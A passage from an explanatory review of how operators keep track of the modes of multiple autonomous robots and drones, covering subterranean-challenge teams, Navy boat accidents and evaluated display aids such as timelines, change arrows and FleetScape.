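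A correct guess about a silent robot's mode might still have changed the supervisor's decision about extending the network. The robots carried eight relay modules that could extend it, but the supervisor used only three. According to the team, this was because the robots worked well enough out of range and the supervisor was too overloaded to think about where to put the relays. An operator has more reason to place a relay for a silent robot if they know it is stuck in a mode that a single command would end than if they believe it has broken down.

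Losing contact with robots was also normal under the team's strategy. During the final, the supervisor let robots explore out of range for 5 to 13 minutes, and the return could take just as long, so a robot could be gone for 26 minutes. In that time it might switch from exploring to recovering, while the screen still showed its last reported position. The supervisor could notice that a robot was overdue, but couldn't tell from that whether it had fallen or was still trying to return.

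The supervisor had a lot of other work. After selecting a different robot, they had to request its map or sensor data and wait for it to arrive, which could take several seconds. Because the team had set the gas alarm at half the official concentration, robot 4 sent 30 gas reports between the 10th and 15th minutes. The supervisor had to go through these while controlling the robots, and scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. In the last seven minutes, the supervisor dealt only with reports of objects and gave the robots no new areas to explore.

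The team also misjudged what one vehicle would do. With 18 minutes left, it launched the aircraft to explore the upper part of a large cave, but the aircraft began exploring the space above the launch area instead. Nobody had marked that space as off limits or used an old software feature that would have made the aircraft cross the entrance gate first. A safety pilot landed it by hand, and it did not fly again. The aircraft was in the intended mode, but that mode did not define where the mission began, so a correct mode label on the supervisor's screen would not have revealed the problem in advance.

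In the two earlier rounds of the competition, operator errors made up a significant share of the team's mistakes. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute these errors to pressure, the use of several computers for different robots, and too little practice in unknown places. The team then moved control of all the robots onto one computer and ran a full field test at least once a month in the year before the final. The supervisor who missed robot 1's recovery was therefore well practised and had a much better interface than before.

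### Why the first Copilot did not scale

CoSTAR, a rival team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot. In an earlier round, a crew member read out tasks from paper checklists, but the organisers then cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022), in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, explain why the first version of Copilot worked for one robot but not for a team.

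The system planned the tasks and reminded the supervisor of them, so the supervisor had less to remember. But the supervisor still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm whether they had succeeded. Setup and launch took about 60 tasks for four robots and would take about 90 for six. With four robots, the list displayed only the four tasks closest in time. If a loose cable delayed one robot, the supervisor had to postpone its tasks and find them again in a long list, which also pushed the robot's sensor readings out of view.

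The team had little chance to discover this in simulation, because its computers could not run a full mission with more than three robots. Real hardware also introduced delays and faults that the simulation lacked.

The redesigned Copilot carried out more tasks by itself, checked the results and tried again after a failure. It involved a person only when a task needed one, for example to decide whether a robot should enter the course. Each robot's tasks appeared next to its health information. The interface reduced more than 30 sensor readings and statuses per robot to one status, chosen by urgency, and flashed it red if the robot had fallen, was low on power or needed help.

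In one preliminary run of the final competition, six robots entered the course in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In the earlier round, the team had needed more than five and a half minutes per robot on average. The interface, the planner and the crew's procedures had all changed between the rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to Copilot alone. Kaufmann and colleagues left measuring the supervisor's workload for later work.

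The team also reports that, as trust grew under the new design, the supervisor did not need to focus on a particular robot unless a critical task appeared. This saves attention but, as with IMPACT's tasks, a robot that looked healthy could be in an unexpected mode without the supervisor checking it. Faster reviews did not necessarily give the supervisor more time to watch the robots either. The team aimed to cut the review of a possible find from 90 seconds to 15, but then let the robots report nearly six times as many, so the supervisor spent about as long on reviews as before.

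Team CoSTAR usually planned for four to six robots, though it had tested with as many as 11. It settled on six mainly because more robots would have overloaded the radio network when they came back into range with their data, so six was not a measured limit on how many one person could supervise. In the final run, some robots failed and the team sent in two spares, so the supervisor had two more vehicles to track mid-mission.

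### Boats that stopped and surged

A mode change that one person has noticed can still be dangerous if whoever controls a nearby vehicle doesn't know about it. Jeans reported for Reuters that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, another autonomous boat ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies had built the two boats.

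The officials evidently knew that one boat had stopped, so they had not simply missed a change. Calling it a mode error would require knowing what the people in charge of the moving boat believed and whether they could have stopped it in time. The moving boat's software also had to detect the obstacle or receive a warning. In the valley, the equivalent would be G1 stopping on a track while G2 followed the same route. Even if the operator saw G1 stop, they would have to remember that G2 was still moving, and stop it, to prevent a collision.

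In another Navy test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel when it unexpectedly sped up. The support boat capsized and threw the captain into the water. The Independent, drawing on the Reuters report, attributes both accidents to software problems and human error. The captain needed to know whether the towed vessel could start its engines by itself, even if directing it was someone else's job. A mode display at a distant control station would not have warned the captain.

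## Which aids for keeping track have been tested?

Researchers could not tell from the field exercises how much any one display helped, but they have also studied individual aids in simulations. Some compared work with and without an aid. Others collected opinions or published a design that operators had not yet used.

| What the operator needs | Aid | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| To see every vehicle's state at a glance | Timeline display | Compared performance with and without it |
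| | L-PRISM state diagram | Built it, but had no results by 2013 |
| To get their bearings after switching vehicles | Camera-view transition | Compared performance under three ways of switching |
| To catch up after an interruption | Arrows beside changed values | Compared performance with and without them, on one vessel |
| To move between control levels | FLEX-IT | Collected ratings and comments, and timed one control mode |
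| | FleetScape | Measured performance and awareness, without a rival display |
| To hear about the changes that matter | Fighter-cockpit display | Designed it, but had not yet evaluated it with pilots |

Only the FleetScape researchers stopped the task to ask operators about the state of the vehicles. For the other aids, any gain in mode awareness is inferred from speed, accuracy or opinion.

### Seeing every vehicle at a glance

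An operator needs to know what each vehicle will do next as well as where it is on the map. Ruff and Calhoun describe an Air Force timeline display that gives each of four vehicles a coloured horizontal bar, with symbols for information about that vehicle. Other bars at the top of the window represent surveillance missions, which the operator can assign by dragging them down to a vehicle's bar. The operator can also use the symbols to send a vehicle back to refuel.

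The researchers settled parts of the design with short tests in which people answered questions about a timeline they were shown. People did about equally well with horizontal and vertical timelines, though most ratings favoured the horizontal one. *Portraying the Passage of Time in a Timeline Interface for Supervisory Control* (Stanard, Dudenhofer and colleagues, 2011) compared a timeline that slid past a fixed marker for the present with a fixed timeline along which the marker moved. People answered more quickly and accurately when the timeline slid past the marker at the faster of two speeds, particularly on questions about planning. These tests show which version is easier to read but not whether a timeline helps a busy operator, because the participants had no other work to do.

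The Air Force researchers tested the timeline in a simulated control station, where people worked with and without it. Without it, they used several windows, mainly the map. Performance was better with the timeline on all twelve types of task, and significantly better on eight. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in twelve on average. The results are not independent, because the same people did all the tasks, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for eight. Ruff and Calhoun do not give the number of participants or the size of the gains, and they were still writing up the experiment in 2013.

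Performance also improved on tasks in other windows, which Ruff and Calhoun take as a sign that the timeline reduced workload and improved people's grasp of the situation. But the timeline also gave people a new way to enter commands, and time saved on commands would help with their other tasks. Testing a version that showed the same information but accepted no commands would separate the two effects.

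A timeline should help mode awareness most when software can predict a change. In the valley, A2's bar could show when its battery will force it into Return, so the operator would expect the change instead of having to notice it. A sudden loss of the radio link would still surprise the operator.

In the experiment, each mission needed only one vehicle and there were few deadlines. The researchers designed a second timeline for missions in which several vehicles must photograph and strike a target in time. It has one line per target instead of one per vehicle. The lowest level of help shows deadlines, the next recommends when to finish each step, and the highest also suggests a vehicle. By 2013 they had started to study this version but had no results.

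L-PRISM (Layered Pattern Recognizable Interface for State Machines) is closer to a diagram of modes. It draws each segment of a mission as a large shape containing the icons or names of the vehicles working on it. It can also show which segments are past, present or future, and give cues when a task changes. In the valley, one shape might stand for searching and another for returning. When A2's battery ran low, its icon would move from the search shape to the return shape. An operator who remembered three aircraft in the search shape could see that only two were left there, without reading any labels.

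This would work less well if a vehicle could change mode within a segment. For example, if G1 reached the end of its route on the way to a possible sighting of the lorry and went into Hold, it would still be assigned to the inspection, so its icon might stay where it was while the robot stood still. A designer could give each mode its own shape, but would then need nine shapes for the valley's two vehicle types, or would have to use the same shape for an aircraft's Route and a robot's Route, although they follow different rules. The researchers had built L-PRISM into the control station and were preparing to test it in simulations and live exercises.

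### Getting one's bearings in a new camera view

When an operator switches from one aircraft's camera to another's, the picture jumps to a different place. The operator may not know which way the new camera is facing or what lies just outside the picture. An Air Force aid replaces the jump with a short virtual flight. The real video fades into a computer-generated view of the same scene, which zooms out, moves to the second aircraft, zooms in and fades back into real video.

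The researchers compared three ways of switching between two simulated aircraft that were far apart:

- In the discrete condition, the new picture appeared immediately.
- In the semi-automatic condition, the view took half a second to rise to about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft. The operator could then look around with a joystick, and pressed a button to start a descent of about five seconds.
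- In the automatic condition, the view rose in the same way, stayed high for two seconds and descended in five, without any input from the operator.

The transition improved people's decisions about where to move the second camera, even though it delayed the new picture. The results also favoured letting the operator control the high view. Ruff and Calhoun note that the automatic version might work just as well with a longer pause at the top. If so, operator control would help only by giving people time to look.

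The 7.5-second automatic transition could be a problem for a larger fleet. The valley's ground robots allow at most 2 seconds per switch. With a 7.5-second transition at every switch, the operator would return to G1 after 87.5 seconds, but G1 can run alone for only 60. The added delay would be smaller if the transition replaced time the operator would otherwise spend working out where they were. The experiment used only two aircraft, so it did not test this trade-off.

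The aid shows an operator where a vehicle is but not which mode it is in. An operator who follows the virtual flight to A2 could learn the terrain and still mistakenly believe that A2 is searching. A designer could add a label showing the vehicle's current and previous modes during the transition, when the operator is probably looking at little else, but the Air Force experiment did not include one.

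### Catching up after an interruption

Software can also mark what changed while the operator was away. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested this with a simulated ship that used its thrusters to hold its position automatically, as some offshore drilling vessels do. The supervisor monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When a reading changed by more than a set amount within five seconds, an arrow showing the direction of the change appeared beside it and stayed there.

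Twenty-two students each worked through twelve scenarios of about five minutes, some with the arrows and some without. In half of the scenarios, they left the display for about two minutes to do a memory and attention task. An alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach", according to rules they had learned.

| Average | Not interrupted, no arrows | Not interrupted, arrows | Interrupted, no arrows | Interrupted, arrows |
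|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 150 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought accuracy back almost to the uninterrupted level and reduced workload. They helped less with speed. Interrupted students took 26.4 seconds to respond correctly without the arrows and 23.9 seconds with them, compared with 14.6 seconds for uninterrupted students without arrows. The 2.5-second gain is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the arrows cannot slow people down.

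Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows did not remove the delay because they helped people returning to a task find out what had changed, but not remember what they had been doing. Similarly, an arrow beside vehicle A2 might show a supervisor that A2's mode had changed, but the supervisor would also need to remember that they were relying on A2 to cover the northern half of the valley.

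When nobody interrupted the students, the arrows did not improve accuracy, and van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that they raised workload. The evidence for that rise is weak. It was about 3 points on a 150-point scale, and the paper reports no direct test of it. The significant result is that the arrows had different effects with and without an interruption, which the 11-point drop after interruptions could produce by itself. The students did complain, however, that the arrows annoyed them and distracted them from the readings. (The paper's closing summary assigns the higher workload to the interrupted students, which contradicts its own results.)

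The interrupted condition is more relevant to a fleet, because an operator who attends to one of five vehicles at a time is returning from an interruption at nearly every visit. Marking only the vehicles that have changed since the operator last looked would help at each return without changing the rest of the display. The maritime experiment supports this idea only indirectly, since it involved one vessel, sensor readings, and students instead of experienced supervisors.

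### Moving between control levels

Changing a vehicle's mode is a common source of confusion, so some designers have tried to make the change easier to follow. The Air Force prototype FLEX-IT, described earlier, was one such attempt. Nineteen operators rated it favourably based on storyboards and a demonstration. They approved of both the ways of giving commands and the ability to move back and forth between control levels.

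Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, then tested a version for several aircraft. Pilots and video-game players used its four control modes in a laptop simulation for 90 minutes, said aloud what they were thinking and filled in questionnaires. The researchers called the interface promising, but Ruff and Calhoun add that participants' comments suggested it needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

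Neither study measured whether people knew which mode an aircraft was in, and ratings are a poor substitute. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports interviews with 27 experts on uncrewed systems about the tools that future supervisors will need. The interviewers asked what the experts expected automation to do rather than which displays they preferred, because earlier research had shown the limits of experts' intuitions about displays. The Air Force timeline tests are a small example, since people preferred the horizontal version but did no better with it.

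The 90% saving in attention mentioned earlier is for FLEX-IT's mode for bending a path on the map. It was calculated by comparing the time people took to draw a path with the estimated time to fly it. This calculation assumes that without the mode the operator would steer for the whole flight, and that with it the operator would not need to check the aircraft after drawing the path.

This mode also makes mode errors possible, because the stick and throttle that fly the aircraft in manual mode bend the planned path in this one. An operator who thinks they are sketching a future route for A1 while it is under manual control will turn the aircraft immediately. An operator who tries to steer A1 away from a hill while in the sketching mode will only change the path on the map. Smooth movement between modes makes them easier to use, but could also make it easier to miss which one is active.

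### What FleetScape's pilots knew about their drones

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) took more care to show the active mode in *FleetScape*. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real room, and sees a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying in it. A flat map, a status list and a control panel float beside the city. The drones inspect buildings by themselves, but the operator can fly one by hand or give it a new route. When the operator takes manual control, the drone turns yellow in the miniature city and on the map, and the list and panel both label it "Manual".

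To keep the modes simple, the operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time while the others carry on, and a drone that finishes a custom route goes back to inspecting the nearest surface. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this made them lose sight of the rest of the mission. The final version zooms more gently and marks the drone.

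Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions. Three others had already helped to refine the system. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions. Some questions were about the inspection as a whole, such as which buildings had drones working on them. Others were about how many drones had stopped their automatic inspection, why each had stopped, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute. A drone could stop because it had lost its position signal, come too close to something, returned to land or come under manual control.

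These questions come unusually close to testing mode awareness directly, because they cover the current state, its cause and what will happen next. The figures below are the pilots' average results, except for the last column, which is calculated from those averages.

| Drones | Questions about drones (maximum 1) | Questions about the mission (maximum 1) | Workload, from 1 to 10 | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
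|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

Going from 5 to 10 drones barely reduced the inspection work that each drone did, but pilots' scores for knowing the drones' state fell by about a quarter. Measuring inspection alone would have missed this decline. Xu and colleagues used interaction and activity times in the simulation to estimate a fan-out of 10.6 drones, which they treat as an upper bound. Pilots' knowledge of the fleet had therefore already worsened at a size within that bound, which fits the earlier argument that a fleet can perform well while its operator is wrong about some of its modes.

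The drop in work per drone at 15 drones, from 38.2 to 32.1, is less informative. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, so if each point counts once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5. Part of the drop probably happened because the drones were running out of points to inspect.

The average awareness scores are also uncertain because there were only six pilots, and scores varied a lot between pilots at 15 drones. Drones lost their position signal more often as the fleet grew, so pilots had more stopped drones to count and explain. A larger fleet may therefore have made the questions harder as well as the supervision. The first question asked how many drones had stopped, so a pilot could answer it correctly with the wrong drone in mind.

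The study cannot show that FleetScape's mode display helped, because the pilots used no other display for comparison. They liked it, and several described zooming in on a drone, dealing with a problem and returning to the overview. But they had trouble selecting moving drones where many were close together, and had to use the status list. With 15 drones, pilots relied more on the automation. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of spacing, progress, sounds and batteries. The pilots' scores fell even though FleetScape played sounds for warnings, finished surfaces, returns and landings.

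### Why not announce every change?

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 written requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 types, one of which is "Robot Mode Change Notification". Their example, from a NASA standard, is that a system shall "notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations". They explain that this helps to prevent mode errors and lets the operator prepare for a change. However, the operator could prepare only if the message came before the change, which the standard's wording does not require.

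Such rules are uncommon. Only ten of the 361 requirements are of this type, and six of 448 in a second collection, none of them from aviation or emergency response. One general rule can cover every mode in a system, so the low numbers do not prove that designers neglected the issue, but they could easily overlook it.

"Safety-critical" also may not cover every important mode change. G2 setting off across soft ground on an unchecked detour would probably count. A2's switch from Search to Return might not, because flying home is the safe response to a low battery, but the switch leaves part of the valley unsearched.

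Announcing every mode change would close that gap, but the number of messages grows with the fleet. If each vehicle changes mode once every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs 5 seconds to read each message and match it to the right vehicle, the messages take up the following share of the operator's time.

| Vehicles | Average time between messages | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
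| 5 | 120 seconds | 4% |
| 12 | 50 seconds | 10% |
| 91 | 6.6 seconds | 76% |

The last row uses the number of real vehicles that one commander had at Fort Campbell. The figures are illustrative, but even a small fleet would have worse moments than its average suggests, such as when all three aircraft lose their radio link at once. One message naming the cause and all three aircraft would be quicker to read than three separate messages.

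Besides taking up time, an alert about one vehicle can make a change in another harder to notice, as in the experiments with an aircraft and a ground robot. If most mode messages need no response, operators will probably start to miss the few that do. The complaints about the maritime arrows suggest that people who are already watching the display may find such messages a nuisance.

A more selective system would separate information that the operator can look up from alerts that require action. Mavridou and colleagues make this distinction, but the experts they interviewed noted that the same information can move from one kind to the other. For example, A2's low battery needs no alert while A3 is free to take over its area, but it does need one after A3 has gone home.

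Several designs alert the operator only to exceptions. IMPACT, for example, warns of late arrivals. Xu and colleagues recommend putting combined dangers first, such as a drone with both a low battery and no position signal. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) applies the idea to a display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. Each icon represents an aspect of the plan, such as its timing or the risk to the drones. It is grey when that aspect is as intended, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one, and the pilot can click on it for details. In studies of the same design approach, people identified abnormal states accurately, but Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated this display with fighter pilots.

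As with plays, a drone could change mode without any visible sign at the top level as long as the plan still worked, because the icons describe the plan.

Any filter also makes mistakes, and the operator may not look for what it leaves out. Suppose one mode change in five matters to an operator with twelve vehicles, or about 14 an hour. A filter that wrongly suppressed one in ten of these would hide about three every two hours. Cook and Smallman warn that automation which monitors other automation is one more system for a person to watch. A list of recent mode changes that stays on the screen without flashing would at least let the operator find the changes the filter left out.
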